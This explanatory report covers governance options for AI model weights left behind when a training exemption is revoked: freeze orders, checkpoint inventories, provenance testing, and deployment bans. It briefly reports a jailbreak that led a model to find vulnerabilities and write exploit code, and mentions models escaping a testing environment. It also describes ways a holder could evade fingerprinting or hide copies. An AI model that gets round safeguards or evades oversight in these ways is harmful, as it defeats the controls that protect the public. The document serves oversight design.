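# What to do with AI model weights when a training exemption is revoked

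## What a revoked training exemption leaves behind

A training exemption is permission to carry out an AI training run that would otherwise be forbidden by a moratorium, a binding halt on AI training above a set amount of computation. An exemption lapses if it reaches the end of its term, and is revoked if an authority withdraws it before then. Either way, the developer may already have a trained or mostly trained model, and somebody has to decide what happens to it.

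No state has adopted such a moratorium, so the evidence on what to do with the model comes from draft agreements, technical work, orders against existing AI models, and the record of arms control and dangerous pathogens. An order against an existing model shows what an authority has done, but a clause in a draft treaty shows only what its drafters considered.

### Why the model outlasts the permission

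An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. During training, chips run the model on large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, often with the extra data needed to resume training from there. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the trained model to get outputs, which is called inference.

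Revoking a training exemption stops further training but leaves the existing weight files intact. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be copied like any other data. A Fortune article (2023) on removing private data from AI models noted that people can easily bring back a deleted model because other digital copies probably exist. This is a journalist's general observation, not a measurement, but the files from an exempted training run would be no harder to copy than any others.

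Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take on H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. It would take a little over a day with 10,000 chips, about twelve days with 1,000, and about two years with 16. The figures appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted.

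They give no matching figure for inference, but their hardware numbers allow a rough estimate. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion one-byte weights. So a cluster that would need two years to train a model at that scale could load a finished one and start using it the same day. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the draft leaves clusters of up to that size unmonitored. Having enough memory only makes it possible to run the model. Serving millions of users takes many more chips, but a small group with one dangerous purpose does not need that capacity.

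*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governance has to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training matter less. Scher and colleagues would rather stop before that point because they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. For one training run, an exemption deliberately gives up the advantage of stopping earlier.

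### The draft agreement as a model regime

The draft by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to show how an exemption would work and where problems would arise. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its Executive Council, at least at first. A Coalition Technical Body would handle monitoring and standards.

The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

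- Above 10^24 FLOP, states may neither carry out a run nor permit one.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve in writing before training starts.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs approval.
- Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training, has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

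The upper limit was already low in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. The post-training ceiling exists mainly because of models older than the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They judged it infeasible to stop people from using the many models whose weights were already openly released, so they settled for preventing large modifications. Although they want a worldwide halt, they do not expect to recover weights once they are public.

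The draft allows exemptions, which it calls carveouts. The Technical Body may authorize them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. A carveout may allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight. The draft sets no time limit for a carveout and no procedure for withdrawing one, and a working exemption would need both.

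The Technical Body may request checkpoints from monitored runs, including the final trained model, and the state concerned must provide them. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs until it considers it safe to proceed. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

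### The missing rule on weights

Those powers all apply to the training run, and none of them determines what happens to the weights that exist when the run stops. This omission has practical effects.

A developer under a pause order still has its checkpoints, and the Technical Body may also have copies it requested during monitoring. The draft requires the Technical Body to keep good security but contains no rule on how long those copies may exist or who may use them afterwards.

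The draft also doesn't clearly forbid the developer from running the halted model. Its chip monitoring is meant to catch prohibited activities such as large-scale training while existing AI services continue, and running a halted model is inference. Operators may have to declare their workloads, so inspectors could well find out which model was running, but no article lists halted models as forbidden. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence, and the draft presumes that unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence. But that presumption concerns the purpose of the training, and an exempted run was authorized when it began.

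Further training is also a problem. An illegal run needs approval to resume, but a new run of less than 10^22 FLOP does not, and sixteen H100s can complete one in about a week. Someone holding the last checkpoint could argue that a week of fine-tuning is a new run rather than a resumption. The Technical Body would presumably disagree, but little in the text supports its position.

The later articles come closer to a rule for the weights but don't contain one. Under Article XI, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring a state to give up AI hardware, or by imposing additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities. A determined Council might read the second power as covering weights. Article XII lets states take forcible action against artificial superintelligence (ASI) projects, which can end when chip clusters or "ASI-enabling assets" are surrendered or destroyed.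 Weights could count as such assets, but the draft's only example, in Article XV, is advanced chip manufacturing equipment.

Article XV, on withdrawal from the agreement, comes closest to a rule on weights. A departing state must help certify that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous systems, including systems above the thresholds. A state that kept such a model and the chips to run it could hardly meet this requirement. But this applies only to departing states, and even then the concrete duty is to remove or disable chips and equipment. Oddly, the agreement requires a destruction certificate for a broken chip but no paperwork for a halted model.

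Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to take effect before anyone had trained a dangerous system, so leftover weights were not their main problem. This may explain why the agreement has no rule for them. They also leave many details to annexes, including how the Technical Body monitors approved runs. An annex or the terms of an individual carveout could supply the missing rule without changing the agreement's principles.

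MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account published in May 2026 that covers all fifteen articles, mentions no rule on weights either. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a proceedings version in July under the same title as the original. The omission is established only for the November 2025 text, so anyone drafting from the agreement should check the articles in the proceedings version before relying on it.

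### Other proposals

Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures for halting or restricting dangerous AI activities, from chip shipment tracking to in-house auditors. The list does not include deleting weights or placing them with a third party. The closest entries are security for model weights and structured access, which lets a limited set of users work with a model under controls. Barnett and colleagues rate weight security as needing significant further effort and structured access as technically ready. The three authors also worked on the draft agreement, so the two documents reflect one team's view of the problem.

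A separate group, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), left the same gap in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. After reviewing recent proposals, they recommended a conditional treaty under which government AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that development paused, but the recommendation includes no steps beyond the pause.

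Their review also shows how much the meaning of an exemption would vary between regimes. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some plans would reserve the largest permitted runs for a joint international laboratory. That laboratory would hold the weights of an exempted run from the start, so there would not be the same problem of getting them away from a private company. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory.

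It is still unclear whether some other plans cover the weights left behind. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal to prevent superintelligence for two decades, includes a licensing regime based on compute thresholds, according to Barnett and colleagues. Their one-paragraph summary does not cover what happens to a model whose licence ends. The abstract of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) lists a ban above the cap, emergency response plans, whistleblower protections and negotiations towards an enforcement agency. The summary and abstract are too short to rule out a clause on weights in the full texts. Answering the question for national licensing bills likewise requires reading each bill.

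### Four ways an exemption can end

"The exemption has ended" can describe quite different situations, and a rule that suits one of them may be wrong for another.

In the simplest case, the training run is finished and the exemption has expired. A company might have trained a large medical model under the exemption, met every condition, and reached the end date with hospitals using the model. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or the company dishonest. But if the exemption mentions only training, it is unclear whether the company was also permitted to keep and use the model.

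The latest checkpoint of an unfinished run may not be much use as a product, but it stores most of the work. Suppose a developer planned a run of 5×10^24 FLOP, about the size of the one behind OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, on 1,000 H100s, which would take about 58 days by the draft's arithmetic. If the authority stops the run four-fifths of the way through, whoever holds the checkpoint and the data needed to resume training can finish in about twelve days. This cuts the breakout time, the time a party needs to return to the forbidden activity once it decides to, by roughly 80 percent. Tests on the unfinished model may also be little help in predicting what it would have become.

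An authority may also revoke an exemption because the developer breached its terms, for example by exceeding its computation limit, using an unapproved training method, or refusing inspectors access to its data. The resulting model could be harmless, but the authority no longer has reason to believe the developer, and every later step starts from the developer's own account of which copies exist. The authority might therefore take the model away from this developer even if it would leave an identical one with an honest company.

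The last case is revocation because the model itself proved dangerous. The developer may have done nothing wrong and may even have reported the problem. Its honesty makes the copies easier to find, but the weights are still unsafe to keep, because a thief or a disloyal employee needs only one copy. The pause power in the draft by Scher and colleagues fits this case best while training is still going on, since a finished run can't be paused.

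Real cases will overlap. A developer might breach the exemption's conditions halfway through a run that was already producing alarming test results, leaving the authority to deal with an untrustworthy holder, a resumable checkpoint and a hazardous model at once.

### The four options

Whatever the reason for the ending, an authority has four basic things it can do with the weights:

- A deployment ban forbids anyone to offer or use the model, while the developer keeps the weights.
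- Research-only access lets approved people use the model for approved studies and for nothing else.
- Custody, or escrow, puts the weights, or the key to them, with a third party who releases them only on stated conditions.
- Deletion destroys every copy of the weights or, where the copies are encrypted, every copy of the key.

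## Freezing the model and listing every copy

All four options require the authority to know which copies of the model exist, and nobody can count them until copying stops. The authority therefore starts with a freeze order, followed by an inventory. The evidence for this stage covers how developers store large models and how well researchers can recognise an altered model.

### The freeze order

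A freeze order requires the developer, and everyone else who has a copy, to stop training, running or moving the model and to keep all records about it. It should take effect without notice, because weights can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up about 2 terabytes (TB), which a link of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 27 minutes, so a day's warning would be long enough to send out more than 50 copies.

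Stopping a training run does little damage because large runs save checkpoints often, but stopping inference can do much more. If the exemption for a medical model has simply expired, a total freeze would immediately take the model away from hospitals. Where nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, the authority could let a few named servers keep running it for a fixed period and stop all other use, including the developer's own.

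Those servers would still need a network connection, but a slow one is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes capping the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips so that text answers still get through, but the chips can't usefully join a training run spread over several sites. The same cap would slow down copying. At one megabyte per second, 2 TB of weights would take 23 days to transfer out, or about six days if compressed to a quarter of that size. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out.

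Keeping records means switching off automatic deletion as well as forbidding manual deletion. Training software can discard old checkpoints to save space. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes a small image model whose training software keeps only the three newest checkpoints and deletes the oldest whenever it writes another. If that setting stays on after the order arrives, it can delete files without anyone intending it. The logs to keep are those of training jobs, storage writes and deletions, network transfers, staff access, and requests to the model. The authority can decide separately, at a later stage, whether to keep some weights as evidence, but only if the files still exist.

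### What the list must contain

A developer asked for "the model" will think of the finished version. Ordinary training makes many more copies than that, as Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out: developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous checkpoints along the way. The inventory should cover:

- the final weights, and any earlier version that the developer finished or released;
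- every checkpoint, with a note of whether it includes the optimiser state, the extra data needed to resume training;
- compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits;
- copies on inference servers and in backups, including backups that a cloud company makes automatically;
- copies that outside evaluators, business partners or the treaty body hold;
- derivative models.

Each entry needs a location, a size, a file format, a date, the names of those with access, and the version it came from.

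An inspector who looks only at shared storage would miss any copies still on the drives inside the training machines. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs on storage systems sold by VAST Data, the author's employer. The pattern suggested that developers first write checkpoints quickly to these local drives, then copy some of them to shared storage.

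A model may also have several compressed versions. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists up to seven versions of each model in one openly released family: the base and instruction-tuned models at 16 bits, and the instruction-tuned model in five compressed formats.

The training code, data and settings belong on a separate list. They contain no weights, but someone with enough chips could use them together to train a similar model. Lockwood, in *storage for LLM training*, puts the data at a few terabytes per trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text), or dozens of terabytes for a leading text model. The settings include the order in which the data was used in training, which one of the recognition tests below depends on. One reason for a separate list is that the authority may want a different rule for these items, since the developer may have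 other, lawful uses for the data and code, and rebuilding a model from them takes a whole new training run.

### How much storage to expect

A rough calculation tells inspectors what to look for. Take a model with one trillion parameters.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| One resumable checkpoint | 12 to 14 | 12 to 14 TB |
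| 100 resumable checkpoints | 12 to 14 each | 1.2 to 1.4 petabytes (PB) |

The checkpoint figure assumes that the developer uses Adam, a common training algorithm, and adjusts every weight. Adam keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. *TierCheck* (2026) adds a 16-bit working copy, which brings the total to 14 bytes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the working copies as rebuildable from the master copy, so 12 bytes are enough. The table also assumes that the developer kept 100 checkpoints, with no shared files and no backups.

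Published figures are close to these. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, allows 5.29 TB for a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes per parameter. Its figure for a trillion-parameter model, extrapolated from smaller models, is 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. Lockwood's rule of thumb is slightly higher, at 16 bytes per parameter.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a recent large example of finished weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, slightly more than in the table's 4-bit row.

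The ratio between the two kinds of file can differ from the table's. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run that saved 923 gigabytes (GB) for resuming training and about 225 GB for serving, a ratio of about four rather than six or seven. This is probably because part of the model stayed fixed during the run, and fixed weights need no optimiser state. The run also linked unchanged files into each saved version instead of copying them. Adding up the folder sizes would therefore overestimate the storage in use, and deleting one version would leave the shared files in place.

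The number of checkpoints is the least certain assumption. Lockwood's 40 runs averaged more than 2,000 checkpoints each, and one run of an 800-billion-parameter model sent a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. At the checkpoint sizes in the table, 2,000 would fill 24 to 28 PB. Developers have good reason to delete most checkpoints during training, so the inventory needs to include deletion records as well as the surviving files.

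### Recognising an exact copy

The standard way to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and finding two different files that share one is practically impossible. The developer, the authority and an outside evaluator can therefore compare hashes to check that they hold the same file, without showing each other the weights.

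Changing even one bit of a file gives it a completely different hash. Compressing the weights, training them for another minute, or saving the same numbers in another format all change the hash. During training in the 8-bit mode that the Olmo-core report describes, the chips hold each weight as a 32-bit master copy and two 8-bit versions, none of which would match the hash of a 16-bit file of the same model. A list of hashes can confirm that a known copy is where it should be, but it can't help find an altered one.

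### Recognising an altered copy

To find altered copies, researchers look for similarities that suggest one model was derived from another. This is called fingerprinting or provenance testing, and the best test depends on what the inspector can access.

An inspector who has both sets of weights can test whether one model descends from the other, using the method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). A neural network starts as random numbers, and its internal units keep traces of their starting values through later training. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The units mostly pair up in their original order if one model descends from the other, and in random order if the two started separately.

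Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

A dishonest holder can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that pairs the units in two different ways and checks whether the pairings agree. It still worked after shuffling and after individual layers were retrained from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee on the rate of false alarms.

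Other weight-based fingerprints also have weak points. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that heavy pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, made two earlier ones fail. Its own method, which compares how models direct attention across a text, still gave similarity scores of at least 0.9879 on the pruned models. A newer paper, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), compares its method with rivals on 29 pairs of models. It leaves larger models, merged models and deliberate evasion for later work.

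Often the inspector can only send questions to a suspect service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works under this limit. It checks whether the suspect model and the original choose the same next word after random prompts more often than the suspect and a set of unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test caught 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives.

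Those rates would probably look worse in a real search, because false alarms would make up a larger share of the models flagged among thousands of unrelated services. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design the test to withstand deliberate evasion.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter test for the same situation. A language model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model also predicts the original's training examples better the later they appeared in the original's training, it almost certainly descends from the original. The chance of a false alarm can be calculated exactly, provided that the developer shuffled the data before training. The paper tested more than 40 derivatives with 1 to 12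 billion parameters, and that chance was at most one in 100 million for all but six. The three derivatives that were hardest to detect had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

This test needs the training data in its original order and up to several million tokens of queries. A developer can easily supply the order if the freeze preserved it. An authority that never secured the order would have to compare outputs instead, which is less certain.

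All of these tests check whether a model descends from one particular training run. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same method on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and their tests correctly found the two unrelated. Fingerprinting would likewise fail to link a revoked model to a copy rebuilt from its code and data, so the separate list of training materials has to cover rebuilding.

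### Models trained on the outputs

Distillation is a harder case, because no weights pass from one model to the other. The student model learns from the teacher's answers, which anyone with access to the service can collect. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent by definition, so their test would not flag it.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can pass on useful ability. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained 24 students, starting from four small models and using answers from three larger ones. Of the 24 students, 19 ended up better than the model they started from, though that count doesn't show how close they came to their teachers. Developers also find the technique worth using in practice. DeepSeek has released six models distilled from its R1 reasoning model, and the smaller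 Apertus models were made in a similar way. How much ability passes presumably depends on the questions asked, the number of answers, and the size of the student. An authority worried about one particular ability would do better to test the student for it than to estimate it from the student's history.

Rawat and colleagues mainly wanted to trace the teacher. Their method needs an earlier version of the suspect model. It measures how much more predictable each candidate teacher's answers have become to the model since that version, and picks the teacher with the biggest gain. It identified the right teacher for all 19 students, and for all seven publicly released models when choosing among ten candidates. In one set of trials, it worked after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

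Deciding whether a model was distilled at all proved harder than picking the most likely teacher. The method needs a cut-off, and the right one may vary by teacher. Accuracy was 83 percent for new students of familiar teachers but fell to 60 percent when the teacher was also new. Giving the teacher unusual instructions during distillation also reduced accuracy sharply. When the investigators had only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven released models.

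A revoked model would normally be a new teacher, which is the difficult case. But the authority, unlike an outside investigator, can get access to the teacher itself. It could have the frozen model produce full reasoning under supervision, and distil a few test students to set the cut-off. The freeze order would need a narrow exception for this work.

Two other methods need less information. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student model's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify which data was used in distillation. On one dataset, its method scored 0.855 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while older methods scored below 0.5.

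Request logs may well be more useful than any of these. According to Rawat and colleagues, the big AI companies already look for distillation mainly through request records and network addresses. A customer who sent millions of varied questions shortly before the revocation is an obvious one to investigate first.

### Where to draw the line for derivatives

The rule is simplest for models built from the weights themselves. The order should also cover fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed versions, however much they have changed. These versions take little effort to make, so if small changes were enough to escape the order, someone would make them. The developer usually knows about these versions, and the tests above can often detect any it leaves off the list.

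A rule that applied to any distilled model with a detectable trace would be too broad. If 32 examples can leave a recognisable trace, a model could have one without having gained any ability worth controlling. Answers from popular models also end up on the web and in other developers' training data, and Rawat and colleagues warn that this has already left today's models heavily entangled.

A more practical rule would separate deliberate distillation from accidental contact with the model's outputs. Anyone who knowingly trained a model on the revoked model's outputs would have to report it. What happens next could depend on why the exemption ended. If the original model proved dangerous, the authority would test the distilled model for the same ability and apply the order only if the test found it. If the developer broke the conditions, the authority might apply the order to the developer's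 own distilled models, so that the developer doesn't profit from the breach, but not to those of honest customers. If the exemption merely expired, the authority would have little reason to pursue distilled models.

Commercial licences use different criteria for what they cover. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, covered derivative works, but the clause that Willison quotes applied only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. That threshold makes sense for a rule about giving credit, but it would not work for a dangerous model, which can do harm without any customers.

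### Signs of a bad list

Inspectors can check the list without trusting the developer's word, by comparing records that ought to agree.

Checkpoint numbers are the easiest place to start. Software usually names each checkpoint after the training step at which it saved the file, so a missing checkpoint leaves a gap in the numbering. The gap may be there because the software deleted the file automatically. After step 2,000 of the font model's run, for example, the disk holds checkpoints 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 because the software has already deleted checkpoint 500. A missing number is suspicious if the deletion log has no entry for it, or if the training log shows a save that appears nowhere else.

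Storage totals provide another check, because the data written minus the data deleted should equal the data still there. This works well for full checkpoints, since one missing checkpoint is about 1 percent of the total in the example above. A 4-bit copy of the weights is only about 0.04 percent, which could easily disappear in rounding, although it is all someone needs to run the model. For compressed copies, records of file access and outgoing transfers are more useful than the totals. An outgoing transfer of half a terabyte with no matching entry on the list needs an explanation.

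The developer's list should also match the records of others who hold copies. An evaluator who received the weights should appear on the developer's list, and the evaluator's own list should show the same file with the same hash. The developer's list is incomplete if request logs show the model answering from a server that isn't on it.

Chip records can reveal derivatives that the developer left off its list. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres recording what their chips did and a verifier re-running a sample of the work to check the records. Large amounts of unexplained chip time could mean unreported fine-tuning or distillation. They caution that most such methods still needed years of development in 2024, and that re-running work requires a data centre that both sides trust. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect both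 to be effective.

These comparisons are good at catching carelessness but much weaker against deliberately hidden copies. As Barnett notes, someone may have taken the weights before monitoring began, or extracted them from the hardware in a way that even tamper-proof logs would not record.

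## Banning deployment while the developer keeps the weights

A deployment ban extends the temporary freeze indefinitely but leaves the weights with the developer. It is the least burdensome of the four options, because nobody has to move or destroy anything and the authority can lift the ban with a letter. It also depends most on the developer's honesty, because the developer still has everything it needs to break the ban.

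### What the order has to name

In ordinary speech, deploying a model means offering it to customers. An order that bans deployment without defining it might therefore leave the developer free to run the model for its own staff, train it further or sell the weights. The order needs to address each kind of use separately.

| Use | What the order forbids | How inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Answering the public's requests with the model, under any product name | Send test questions and compare the answers with the frozen model's |
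| Business customers | Serving the model under contract or through cloud companies | Read the customers' contracts and the cloud companies' request logs |
| Internal use | Running the model for staff or for other software | Compare records of what each chip loaded with the list of copies |
| Further training | Fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling the model | Look for unexplained chip time and new checkpoints |
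| Transfer | Giving anyone else the files or remote control of them | Compare outgoing traffic and drive inventories with recipients' records |

The first two are the easiest to check because outsiders hold some of the evidence. A customer who can still use the model can report that. For internal use and further training, nearly all the evidence is in the developer's own records.

The order should identify the model by its weights, using the hashes and the list of derivatives from the inventory. Product names are unreliable identifiers because a company can sell one set of weights under two names, as Anthropic did in the case below.

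### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The nearest real example is a US export-control order that restricted access to an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not needed an exemption to train the model, but the case still shows what happens when a government takes a finished model out of use and leaves the weights with the developer.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both products run on the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed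 the directive came from the Commerce Department.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both products for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the shutdown as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

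The government cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

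Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Most of the public detail about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that those reasons were weak.

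On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, in which a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it.

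By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to some new models for testing, share information about jailbreaks faster, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It described these commitments as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals, so they may not have been formal conditions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

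Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions anyone moving, sealing or deleting the weights. The company evidently kept them, since it restored the service a day after the controls ended. The company also did not disclose whether its American staff kept using the model internally, which the directive, as Anthropic described it, did not forbid.

A deployment ban on some users becomes a ban on all users if the developer can't tell which ones are banned. Developers can identify named organisations much more easily than users' nationalities, which is why Mythos 5 could return early to some customers. An authority that wants hospitals to keep access to a medical model should therefore list the hospitals by name.

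The new classifier changed the service around the model. It protects against customers who reach the model through Anthropic, but someone running the weights directly could leave it out. Similar terms would help little if the authority was worried about the developer itself or a thief.

### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a standing power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's supply on the market, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal generally stops further supply, while a recall also covers products customers already have.

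The Commission may use this power "where necessary and appropriate". The same article lets it request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU, but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Before requesting anything, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which would resemble the outcome in June.

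In urgent cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The regulation has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

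The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land notes that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

The Commission has talked about recalls but appears not to have ordered one. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and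 Anthropic for information about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the Act, with measures up to removal from the market and fines.

Staffing may limit how far the EU AI Office can use its enforcement powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

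The Commission's power under the AI Act would only partly fit a revoked training exemption. A developer that broke the terms of a moratorium would not necessarily have broken the Act, so the Commission might need separate grounds. The withdrawal clause also applies only to the market, so it does not require a provider to stop running a withdrawn model internally or to give up the weights.

It is already unclear how far the Act applies within a developer's own systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported questions about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Commission could try to limit internal use through a risk-reduction measure instead, but that would require the evaluation first.

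### The internal-use gap

The main weakness of a deployment ban is that the developer can still use the model internally. It can have the model write code, plan experiments and check results. It can also use the model to build the next one, by generating training examples or scoring the new model's answers during training. The developer would still get much of the benefit of having trained the banned model. A developer might even train a model for this purpose, which is a reason for the exemption itself to specify whether a ban would cover internal use.

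Generating training data with the retained weights can take little computing power. Suppose a developer wants a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about 2×10^12 FLOP per token, or about 4×10^21 FLOP in total. At the chip speeds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s would need about three days. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, and at a tenth of the efficiency the sixteen chips would need a month. Even at that lower efficiency, a developer with 10,000 H100s would need only a little over an hour.

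The total is also less than half of the 10^22 FLOP at which that draft starts to require approval for training, so a monitor looking only for large training runs would miss it. Anyone monitoring inference would have to answer harder questions.

To tell whether the developer is running the model at all, inspectors would need records from individual machines. A trillion-weight model compressed to 4 bits fits in the memory of eight H100s, which are usually in a single server. A large developer has thousands of chips running other models, so its electricity use and total network traffic would reveal very little.

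The developer may lawfully run several models of similar size, so inspectors need a way to tell which one is running. They could require a record of the weight files that each server loads, then re-run a sample of logged requests on the model named in the log. If the new answers don't match the logged ones, another model may have produced the logged answers. This check applies the re-running method that Scher and Thiergart describe, and it is also limited because inspectors can't sample work that the developer never logged.

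If the order permits some internal use, such as maintaining the hospitals' service or approved research, inspectors have to judge the purpose of each request. A request to find an error in training code could come from a safety test or from work on the next model. Using the banned model to score another model's outputs is even harder to spot, because it may return only a number each time and the traffic can stay inside the building.

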